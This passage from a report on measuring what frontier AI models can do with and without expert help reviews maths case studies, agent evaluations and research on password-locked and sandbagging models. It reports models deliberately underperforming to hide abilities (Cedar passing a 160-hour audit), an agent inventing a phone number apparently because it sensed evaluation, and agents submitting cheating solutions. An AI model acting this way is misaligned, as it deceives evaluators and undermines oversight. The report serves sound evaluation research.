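| Could automatic search replace the advice? | Bits in a choice from a fixed menu | Doesn't work for free text |
| Where does the model get stuck? | Milestones completed with and without help | Someone has to define the milestones |
| Did the expert supply part of the answer? | Number, type and full text of interventions | Requires judgement |
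| Was the expert worth her fee? | Expert minutes and the gain on held-out tasks | Time varies widely between experts |
| How many extra attempts would match the advice? | Score against computing at the time of use | Depends on the scaffold |
| How does the gain compare with a larger training run? | Compute-equivalent gain | Needs comparable models with known training compute |

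## Judging reports of experts and frontier models on open problems

Experts who obtain new results with a model rarely measure how much information they gave it or how much time they spent, yet their reports are the most striking evidence that expert guidance can bring out something new. An open problem has no answer key that could leak, and a correct proof is an achievement whether the ideas came from the expert or the model. However, these reports usually lack a record of what the expert contributed, a count of failed attempts, and a test of the model alone.

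### GPT-5 and a physicist's warm-up question

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects case studies by scientists at OpenAI and several universities. The first chapter covers results that the scientists already knew but that, as far as they could tell, the model had not seen.

Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, had worked out the hidden symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. When he asked GPT-5 Pro for them, it answered after five minutes, wrongly, that there were none beyond trivial ones. He opened a new session and asked the same question about empty, flat space, where the equation is simpler, and the model answered correctly after ten minutes. He then repeated the black hole question in the same words, and after 18 minutes the model gave the full answer, which matched his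 own paper.

Lupsasca told the model nothing about the black hole equation, not even that its first answer was wrong, so he gave away little of the answer. But he asked the question cold only once, and a second cold attempt might have succeeded too. Ten cold attempts as long as the first would have taken less than an hour. The successful attempt also ran more than three times as long as the failed one.

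Knowing the answer also let Lupsasca see that "no symmetries" was wrong and that it was worth continuing. On an open problem, a physicist might have believed the model and stopped. The warm-up could become transferable guidance, for instance as a standing instruction to solve the simplest limiting case first, and Bubeck and colleagues suggest using it on other equations.

Sébastien Bubeck's own experiment involved even less guidance. It concerned gradient descent, an algorithm that looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. A recent paper had studied how large the steps can be if no step may improve on the last by more than the step before it did. Its first version proved that step sizes up to $1/L$ guarantee this, where $L$ measures how sharply the slope can change, and that step sizes above $1.75/L$ do not. Its second version proved the guarantee for all step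 sizes up to $1.75/L$. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked for a better bound. After 17 minutes it proved $1.5/L$, which closes two-thirds of the gap. He checked the proof and read the model's reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web.

Bubeck also reports that this was the first paper he tried, so readers know there were no earlier failures on other papers. OpenAI's internal models, which can reason for hours, later derived $1.75/L$ from the question alone, without the first version of the paper. It seems that one model partly reached the result with help and a stronger one reached it without help. But the optimal bound was public by then, and Bubeck doesn't explain how he ruled out that the internal models had seen it.

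The immunologist Derya Unutmaz showed GPT-5 Pro unpublished data on immune cells treated with a drug that blocks their use of sugar. The model predicted that a brief dose of the drug while making CAR-T cells (immune cells engineered to attack cancer) would make them better at killing cancer cells. His laboratory had already found this but not published it. The result is encouraging, but a random guess between "better" and "worse" would be right half the time.

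The collection also contains four new mathematical results, which the human contributors verified. Bubeck and colleagues warn that outcomes may be hard to reproduce because they may depend on small details of the first prompt and the follow-ups. If so, a single failure without an expert is weak evidence that the model needed expert help.

### The AI co-mathematician with and without mathematicians

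*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workbench in which one AI agent coordinates others that search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review each other's drafts. The paper reports a benchmark score and several collaborations with mathematicians, and the two are easy to confuse.

The co-mathematician earned this score without being able to ask anyone for help. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, entered the problems from the hardest tier itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress. The system had up to 48 hours per problem and solved 23 of 48 (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, scored 19% in Epoch's standard harness, which limited its tokens, while the co-mathematician had no such limit. The 29-point gain therefore comes from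 a better scaffold and more compute, with no contribution from mathematicians.

In the collaborations, people worked with the same system. Marc Lackenby gave it an open question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of problems in group theory. A presentation describes a group by listing generators and relations between them. The question is whether every finite group has a finite presentation in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite. The system set one team of agents to prove this and another to disprove it. It returned a proof that one of its own reviewers had marked as flawed. Lackenby saw that the strategy was clever and that he knew how to fill the gap. He explained how, and the system wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. He then generalised the result, added examples and fixed two small errors that a final AI review had found.

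This is a real expert round on an open problem. It differs from the older experiments on code repair, in which people seemed to help mainly by diagnosing errors better than the model did. Here the AI reviewer found the error and the human repaired it. It is unclear from the published account whether the repair was routine or the hardest step in the proof. To find out, an evaluator could give the system the flawed draft, tell it only that a reviewer had found a gap, and let it try ten times to fix the proof.

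Two other mathematicians helped earlier. Gergely Bérczi wrote a note on a set of conjectures about Stirling coefficients that gave background, known methods and a promising direction from his earlier work with another AI system. The co-mathematician found that one conjecture was false in the two smallest cases and produced proofs of two conjectures, which were still under human review when the paper appeared. Semon Rezchikov supplied papers and agreed on a precise statement of a technical problem in geometry. The system then proved a key lemma, and the proof passed careful checking. Other AI systems had failed when Rezchikov gave them the same prompt, but Zheng and colleagues point out that single attempts without controlled conditions don't support firm conclusions.

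The benchmark could have measured what mathematicians add. The system failed on 25 of the 48 problems. If mathematicians had commented on half of those failed attempts, and the system had retried the other half without comments, the difference in success rates would have been direct evidence.

The collaborations have no such denominator. Zheng and colleagues describe three users and thank more than 30 people for testing the system. They write that many users had successes and others found it less effective, but don't count either group. They also report that when an agent can't repair a flaw, repeated review sometimes pushes it towards an argument that is still wrong but whose error the reviewers no longer see. A human referee may miss the error too.

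### Counting what a model solves alone

In September 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark that counts successes without an expert. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026 and most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. For each conjecture, it gets one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours.

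GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. Counting these, it solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
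| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and Astra found that no fixed fraction works.

The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five.

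These figures provide a baseline for judging expert help. On problem 548, which Astra solved in one of three attempts, a success soon after an expert's comment could easily be luck. On most of the other problems, it would be much stronger evidence that the comment helped. Epoch completed 172 attempts at 56 of them, two to five per problem, and all failed. At 95% confidence, these failures put the average success rate below about 2% per attempt. The limit is much looser for any single problem, since even five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

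The score may also underestimate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. An expert who helped only with Lean might raise the score without contributing a mathematical idea.

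The First Proof project counts unaided successes differently. Mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved but never posted online. For the second set of ten, the organisers ran four AI systems, and expert referees judged the written proofs without knowing their source. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that at least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. These problems were probably easier than Bloom's, and the proofs didn't have to be in Lean.

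Neither project includes a group of attempts with expert guidance, and models' unaided performance is improving fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, by anyone and by any means. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month, which included 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). A mathematician who had coached Astra to a solution of one of those problems in September might have concluded that AI could not solve it alone, and the October release might have shown that conclusion to be wrong.

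The papers in that release need checking too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites a Retraction Watch report of 8 October that OpenAI had withdrawn some of them. It also lists a November report that a mathematician at Anthropic claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Readers need to know whether the proof is right and which parts came from the mathematician before they count such a claim as evidence about expert help.

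### An enzyme system with two claimants

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual genetic system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They chose 20 to study more closely. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside one of these genes and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

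Anthropic said that its scientists supplied only the initial instructions and the laboratory work. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes the prompt as a request for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme. The instruction is broad, but someone had chosen a promising family of enzymes and a suitable database. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers did not publish the exact prompts.

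Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years but had not yet published its work. The group had also used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. He asked whether Anthropic had trained later models on that material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work.

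The dispute concerns both who deserves credit and what Claude can do. If Mestre's group found the system first and Claude found it independently, the group deserves priority, and the search is still good evidence of Claude's capability. If the group's findings reached Claude through training, Claude had expert help that nobody at Anthropic meant to give, and the agents may have partly recognised the system rather than discovered it.

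Anthropic could help separate these possibilities by giving the same prompt and database to a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen group shared its findings. If that model also noticed the repeats, the conversations could not be the reason. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model is also weaker. Neither result would show what the system does, which remains unknown. Independent scientists had not reviewed the work when Anthropic announced it.

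### Long tasks and small interventions

Many useful tasks are too long and messy for a benchmark. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, proposes *open-world evaluations* for them, in which an agent attempts one or a few such tasks in a real setting. People may step in when the agent gets stuck, and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the logs. The aim is to find the most an agent can do and to give early warning of abilities that may soon be common.

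In the team's first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 built a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone and took it through Apple's review. The team had spent eight hours setting up the agent and done two practice runs. In the real run, the agent developed and submitted the app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000. Only about $25 of that went on development and submission, and most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

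People intervened five times. Four interventions dealt with Apple's rules or faults in the setup, such as a security prompt that only a human may approve and a crash of the agent software. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details the team had already given it. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent searched its memory briefly, did not try to sign in, and then recovered by finding another key in its expected location. The advice may only have prompted the agent to look again, so even counting it as one intervention can overstate what the human contributed.

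A count can also miss problems. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, and nobody noticed until later. Kapoor and colleagues suspect it did this because it detected that it was being evaluated. The team had also told it that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, which was an incentive not to ask.

They advise deciding beforehand what help is allowed, documenting when, why and how people step in, and releasing the logs and costs. They see human help mainly as a way past incidental obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. METR would call most failures at such obstacles spurious. In expert rounds, people also advise on the substance of a task, and evaluators should list that advice separately.

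One evaluation in their survey directly compares guided with unguided work. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train a small neural network to behave like a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that cheated. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and its network solved multi-step computations that were not in its training data. This comparison is close to what an evaluator wants from an expert round, but open-world evaluations seldom repeat a run more than a few times, so luck could explain the difference.

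Research tasks have been harder. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for two research projects, but the original researchers rejected both results. Counting only completed engineering steps would have made the agents look successful. The study also suggests that experts might be most useful in choosing and interpreting experiments. One test would be to send the original researchers' objections back to the agents and have other experts judge a second version.

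OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. If, hypothetically, agents completed 60 of 100 such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30 without help. OpenAI's statement covers only successful tasks, so to judge whether the interventions worked, we would also need to know how often people intervened and the task still failed.

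### How selective reporting inflates the evidence

Tao observes that in most public evidence on AI and mathematics "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom list five faults in such evidence: this reporting bias, undisclosed costs, undisclosed human guidance, solutions that may already exist in the literature, and the lack of systematic comparisons between models.

Selection alone can make useless expert advice look effective. Suppose that 200 mathematicians each choose a different open problem, and that a model solves each problem in 2% of attempts. Each mathematician gives five rounds of advice, the model makes one attempt after each round, and the advice makes no difference. Each mathematician then has a 9.6% chance of at least one success, so about 19 of the 200 will end up with a solved problem and a transcript in which an expert's comment comes just before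 the solution. The other 181 will have nothing to announce, and a reader who sees only the 19 reports will probably conclude that expert advice works.

Selection inflates the apparent success rate and the apparent value of the advice, but it doesn't make the proofs wrong. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the announced results an "existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to mathematics, and one correct proof is enough for that, however many attempts failed.

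OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of ten mathematical results by Astra shows why such reports are hard to judge. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that an OpenAI researcher acknowledged failures on other major problems, but that the company did not disclose how many there were, what they cost or how much guidance the model had received. The results came with Lean proofs, but mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company also had reason to be careful about novelty, because in October 2025 one of its vice presidents had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems when it had found existing solutions in the literature.

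Choosing the problem can also help a model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an observer who says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Those models may have had the ability all along, but whoever asked them knew that an AI could solve the problem, which makes it much easier to pick the right question and keep going.

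The cases in this section differ greatly in how well they guard against selection:

| Report | Were failures counted? | Record of the help | Result without the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, step sizes | Yes, it was the first paper tried | Prompt and proof published | Stronger models later needed only the question |
| GPT-5, black hole symmetries | Only on this problem | Conversation published | One failed attempt |
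| Co-mathematician, Lackenby's problem | No | Summary of the session | One proof with a gap |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Yes, on all 68 conjectures | No help given | 2 solved |
| Anthropic's enzyme search | No | Exact prompts not published | Anthropic says the search was unaided |
| iPhone app | One task, one full run | Logs released, interventions described | Not tested |

Calculating a success rate from these stories requires a list of every problem on which an expert and the model worked, including those they abandoned after ten minutes. The safest way to get such a list is to choose the problems in advance. Bloom's 68 conjectures, or at least those still open, would suit this well.

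Full transcripts would show what kind of help the expert gave. Lupsasca's shows that he supplied a simpler question and no part of the answer. But a transcript doesn't show all of the help. Bérczi's note drew on experiments with another system, and an expert who has thought about a problem for years may put the key idea into the opening prompt without noticing. The record should therefore include the notes, papers and earlier conversations that went into the first prompt.

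The most useful addition would be an unaided re-run, which requires only computing time. Using the same model, the evaluator should start some runs from the bare problem and others from the failed attempt just before the decisive comment. From the failed attempt, she can run the model ten times with the comment and ten times without it. If the advice helped, the runs with the comment would succeed clearly more often. By contrast, if the 19 lucky mathematicians repeated their five rounds, only about two would succeed again, with or without their advice.

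Re-running with a newer model also shows whether the expert is still needed. *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* describes a problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and another version of GPT-5.4 also solved it once a general scaffold was in place. Later models may learn a solution in training once it is public, so Epoch plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training ended. The re-run is therefore best done before the solution is public, while the original model is still available.

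## What it means when expert rounds bring no gain

Suppose the statistician's three rounds had left the model's score on the clinical trial datasets where it started, at 47%. The model may have been unable to do better with any setup within the evaluator's budget, or the statistician may not have found the setup that would have helped. With an ordinary model nobody can tell which, because nobody knows its true limit. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability that they know a model has, then testing which methods bring it back.

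### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. A model's score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover. They then tried to recover it through further training without the password. Further training changes the model's weights, which expert rounds do not, but the experiment still shows how a search can miss ability that a model has.

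Under one definition, a model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability. If the task is to translate single French words, the evaluator may tell the model to act as a professional translator but may not give it a French-English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from an evaluator if such a prompt exists but the evaluator doesn't know it.

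On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because each multiple-choice demonstration gives the model less information and is easier to memorise.

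Recovery also carried over between tasks. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and a model with hidden skills in both programming and mathematics improved at one after training on the other. Results on the multiple-choice questions varied more by subject. But Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from an area where nothing had been hidden helped little, so an evaluator who doesn't know which skills are hidden may train on the wrong tasks.

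Poor demonstrations worked less well. Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password. An evaluator who has no good demonstrations but can recognise right answers can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden programming skill, provided the locked model did not start out too weak. The method worked less well in mathematics when the locked model had learned to imitate a very poor model, because it then rarely produced a right solution to learn from.

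Both approaches depend on someone who understands the task. If the hidden ability exceeds that of every human, nobody can write a good demonstration, and graders may not recognise a better answer. Expert rounds have the same weakness. A mathematician can repair a strategy she understands, but without a proof checker she may reject a sound one that is new to her.

### A skilled team that missed a hidden ability

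*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer parallel to a failed expert search. *Sandbagging* means underperforming on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability, and a second team of three or four researchers had to identify which ones did. In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them.

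The team judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three models that hid nothing, and were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was hiding its ability on many of the tests. The team had tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, some of them deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. These prompts raised Cedar's scores less than they raised the scores of two models that hid nothing.

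So a skilled team can work for 160 hours and miss a large ability. But this team's members were experts in AI, not in the subjects of the tests, and they were looking for signs of concealment instead of correcting the model's work. Taylor and colleagues also had the first team try to defeat the search, which made it harder than looking for an ability that had merely been overlooked.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test the team tried, training Cedar on a single correct demonstration from that test fully restored its performance. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, the other sandbagging model, which underperformed only on the InterCode-CTF security exercises. Later analysis showed that one demonstration from those exercises would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. Demonstrations from other tests helped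 Cedar on many tasks but did not improve Oak's security skills, so the transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found can fail when a model hides only one skill.

### When training lifts a model that was hiding nothing

Training also raised the scores of models that hid nothing. One of them gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions after a single demonstration, and an ordinary model used for comparison gained 10 points on a reasoning test. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the demonstration contained a winning sequence. Even Oak's 35-point gain was far larger than the 13 points its password added.

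These gains are false positives in a test for sandbagging, but they may reveal an ordinary elicitation gap, which matters when measuring how well a model can perform. Some of the gain may also be new learning or answer leakage, as in noughts and crosses, so an evaluator can't report the score after training as the original model's capability. A large rise after one demonstration is still a good reason to doubt the result of a failed expert search and to look for a prompt that has the same effect.

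Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers train models on the tested task whether or not they suspect a problem.

### Different models need different methods

In a later study, prompting mostly worked and training mostly did not. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several methods on two kinds of locked model that Hofstätter and colleagues had designed for a 2025 study. The "circuit-broken" kind uses a different form of training to suppress the ability. The table shows accuracy after each recovery attempt, for a base model and one trained to follow instructions.

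| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
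| Adjusting selected parts of the network | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Five worked examples beat full fine-tuning by 30 points or more on the password-locked models, but did 32 points worse than fine-tuning on the circuit-broken base model. The study used multiple-choice questions, on which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of demonstrations, so the fine-tuning may have had too few demonstrations. The last row is the researchers' own method, which finds parts of the network that behave differently when the model underperforms. It was the most consistent of the five methods, but it requires access to the model's internals.

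Niyigaba and colleagues also used prompts to make ordinary models underperform, without changing their weights. Worked examples then raised Qwen3-32B's score on a general knowledge test by 46 points but lowered Mistral-24B's by 9. An evaluator who tried only worked examples on Mistral-24B would have found no gain and might have stopped there, even though full fine-tuning raised its score by 44 points.

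### Is an overlooked ability like a hidden one?

In all of these experiments, researchers suppressed the abilities on purpose. Cedar, for example, was trained to imitate a weaker model on any prompt without the password. An ability that is undiscovered only because the model lacks a good instruction may be easier to bring out, because there is no such training to overcome.

An overlooked ability may also be harder to elicit than a locked one. A locked model has learned the whole skill and a simple rule about when to use it, so one demonstration can be enough to change the rule. An overlooked ability may depend on several things at once, such as a better tool, a longer memory and an unusual method. The gains on InterCode-CTF came from many small repairs to the scaffold, and no single one would have produced them. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that real hidden abilities may also be less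 prominent in the model than the ones they trained into it, and that a real model may never produce good answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

How an ability was hidden also affects how hard it is to recover. In a toy experiment with very small networks, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock models locked from the start of training as to unlock models locked by fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that works out for itself when to underperform might resist recovery more actively, or might reveal what it is doing in its written reasoning.

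None of these studies had subject experts coach a locked model, though doing so would be a useful test of expert rounds. One team could hide skills such as analysing clinical trials behind a password, and statisticians who don't know the password could run their usual three rounds. The share of hidden skills they recovered would help estimate how often such rounds find an ability the model has. That estimate would cover only skills that somebody has already seen the model use.

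### From "no gain" to "it can't"

To conclude from a number of failed expert rounds that a model can't do a task, an evaluator has to assume that:

1. the experts were competent to bring the ability out;
2. they tried enough different methods;
3. the model cooperated;
4. the tasks were representative of the ones that matter;
5. the test was sensitive enough to detect a gain.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines a similar chain of assumptions for dangerous abilities and explains how several can fail.

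An expert who knows the subject may still give unhelpful guidance, because the best strategy for a model can differ from the best one for a person. In a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did. An expert who taught an agent to work more like a careful human might make it perform worse. The usual safeguard is to involve several experts and use automatic search as well.

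More rounds don't necessarily mean more methods. A fifth round with the same expert may only refine an idea that failed in the first, much as gains shrink quickly in automatic searches. The results for Mistral-24B show why an evaluator should count the kinds of change the experts tried as well as the rounds. She should also check that no spurious failures remain, which METR defines as faults with an easy general fix, since any of these could hide a gain.

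The third assumption is the hardest to check. Redwood Research offers two ways to support it. A developer can argue that sandbagging is unlikely, for example because the model can't devise the strategy, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or it fails hard questions more often than easy ones. Or the developer can train against sandbagging and show that the training would have removed it. The first kind of evidence is weaker than it looks. Cedar passed for a weak but honest model because it had learned to make the same mistakes as one. Redwood Research did not think the models available when it wrote could sandbag in a targeted way, but Niyigaba and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which models underperformed on purpose without being told to.

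Expert rounds can help with models that might avoid promising strategies during reinforcement learning so that training never rewards them. Redwood Research suggests that a person could name a strategy and check whether the model carries it out competently, which is very close to an expert round. If the model bungles a method it uses well elsewhere, the expert has learned something even though the score hasn't improved.

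Oak illustrates the fourth assumption, since a test that left out security exercises would have missed its hidden skill. Redwood Research gives a similar example with ten dangerous tasks, split evenly between training and testing. If a model sandbags on only one task and that task falls in the test half, the sandbagging will go undetected.

The fifth assumption is that the test is large enough to detect a gain. If a test as small as the statistician's shows no gain, the true improvement could still be 8 points.

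### How far a failure should change the evaluator's mind

Let $h$ be the probability, before the rounds, that the model has the ability, and let $c$ be the chance that the rounds would reveal it if so. If the rounds never produce a false success, then after a failure

$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{no gain}) = \frac{h(1-c)}{h(1-c) + (1-h)}.$$

Suppose $h$ is 30% and each of the five assumptions has an independent 80% chance of being true. If the search succeeds only when all five hold, $c$ is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. A failed search then lowers the probability that the model has the ability only from 30% to 22%, even though each assumption was likely to be true.

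Adding experts helps only with problems that the experts don't share. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each expert has a 50% chance of revealing an ability if the model has it. After five independent failures, the probability that the model has the ability drops from 30% to 1.3%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that something would defeat every expert, such as an uncooperative model or the wrong tasks. The probability after five failures is then 8.8%, and adding more experts can't bring it below 7.9%.

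A negative result is therefore more useful if the evaluator says which of these common obstacles she has checked. A report that five experts found no gain is weaker evidence than a report that three experts found none, that fine-tuning on a few demonstrations also produced none, and that the tasks came from two independent sources.

### How much searching an evaluator owes

For many decisions, an evaluator doesn't need to keep searching indefinitely. Redwood Research distinguishes what people could get a model to do from what the model might do differently once it is deployed. To assess the first, the evaluator needs a team at least as capable as the people it stands in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more members and more skill than the likely pool of lone terrorists. But no team can stand in for everyone who might work on a model with public weights.

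By this standard, 220 minutes with a statistician may be enough if the likely user is a hospital analyst with a free afternoon, but it is not enough if a drug company plans to have ten statisticians work with the model for months. Matching a typical user's effort may also be too little, since one inventive user can publish a prompt that others copy.

The standard rises over time as scaffolds and methods improve. Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation periodically, which lets a developer respond to new results as long as it keeps the model on its own servers.

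An evaluator can allow for some of what the search missed by using a *safety margin*, which means acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. If the danger level is a 60% success rate and the margin is 15 points, she acts at 45%, so the model that stayed at 47% after its expert rounds is already above the threshold for action. METR counts some spurious failures as successes for a similar reason, but this corrects for particular faults instead of lowering the threshold by a fixed amount.

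The size of the margin should depend on how much earlier searches missed. On InterCode-CTF, a better design and more attempts raised GPT-4o's score by 62 points. If the danger level were 60%, a margin that wide would be useless because every model would exceed it. A margin can therefore make up only for the small gaps left by a thorough search.

### What developers promise and what outsiders can do

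In their safety frameworks, the policies that contain their if-then commitments, developers seldom explain why their elicitation is thorough enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. OpenAI scored 90% for justifying how comprehensive its elicitation is, including whether it matches what realistic attackers could do. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%, and five companies scored 0%.

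The frameworks scored lower on accounting for improvements made after training, such as better scaffolds or further fine-tuning. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes that affect risk, such as the falling cost of elicitation. A company that ignores these changes may still be relying on a negative result long after attackers have gained better tools.

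Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not their practice, so a company may do more or less than its framework says. The scores also involve judgement, and they apply to the versions the researchers read, though companies sometimes revise their frameworks.

Outside evaluators could provide a check, but they often have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build their own scaffolds or repeat failed runs.

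The team had 160 person-hours when it cleared Cedar, with four people working full time for a week. Twenty business days would give them 640.

The type of access matters as much as the time. *Black-box* access lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's reasoning. That is enough for expert rounds, and the reasoning can help an expert tell a refusal from a real limit. *Grey-box* access also gives evaluators some internal information and lets them fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning was the decisive method against Cedar. *White-box* access lets evaluators see all of the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces the risk of missing a dangerous capability. It also increases the risk of leaks, though they think technical and legal safeguards can probably control that risk.

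Even an evaluator with good access may not be free to report what they find. All twelve companies in the framework study scored 0% on committing to let external evaluators report their findings without interference.

### When another expert is worth the money

An evaluator who has found nothing has to decide whether to hire someone else. At 150 dollars an hour, the rate in Anthropic's study of automated researchers, a 40-hour week costs 6,000 dollars. In the earlier example, the model has a 30% chance of having the ability, and there is a 20% chance that something prevents every expert from revealing it. Otherwise, each expert has an even chance of revealing the ability if it exists. The first expert therefore has a 12% chance of finding it, and a week of her work is justified if the discovery would prevent a loss of more than 50,000 dollars.

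After five failures, the sixth expert has a 0.5% chance of success, so the loss has to exceed about 1.2 million dollars to justify consulting them. A company choosing software for its accounts department would stop long before that. A developer testing for catastrophic misuse might not, since OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Continuing the search can also prevent needless caution, such as delaying a release or restricting a harmless model.

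But hiring a sixth expert is probably a mistake. By that point, if the model has the ability, there is a nearly 90% chance that no expert could have revealed it. The next $6,000 would be better spent on a fine-tuning run or a fresh set of tasks.
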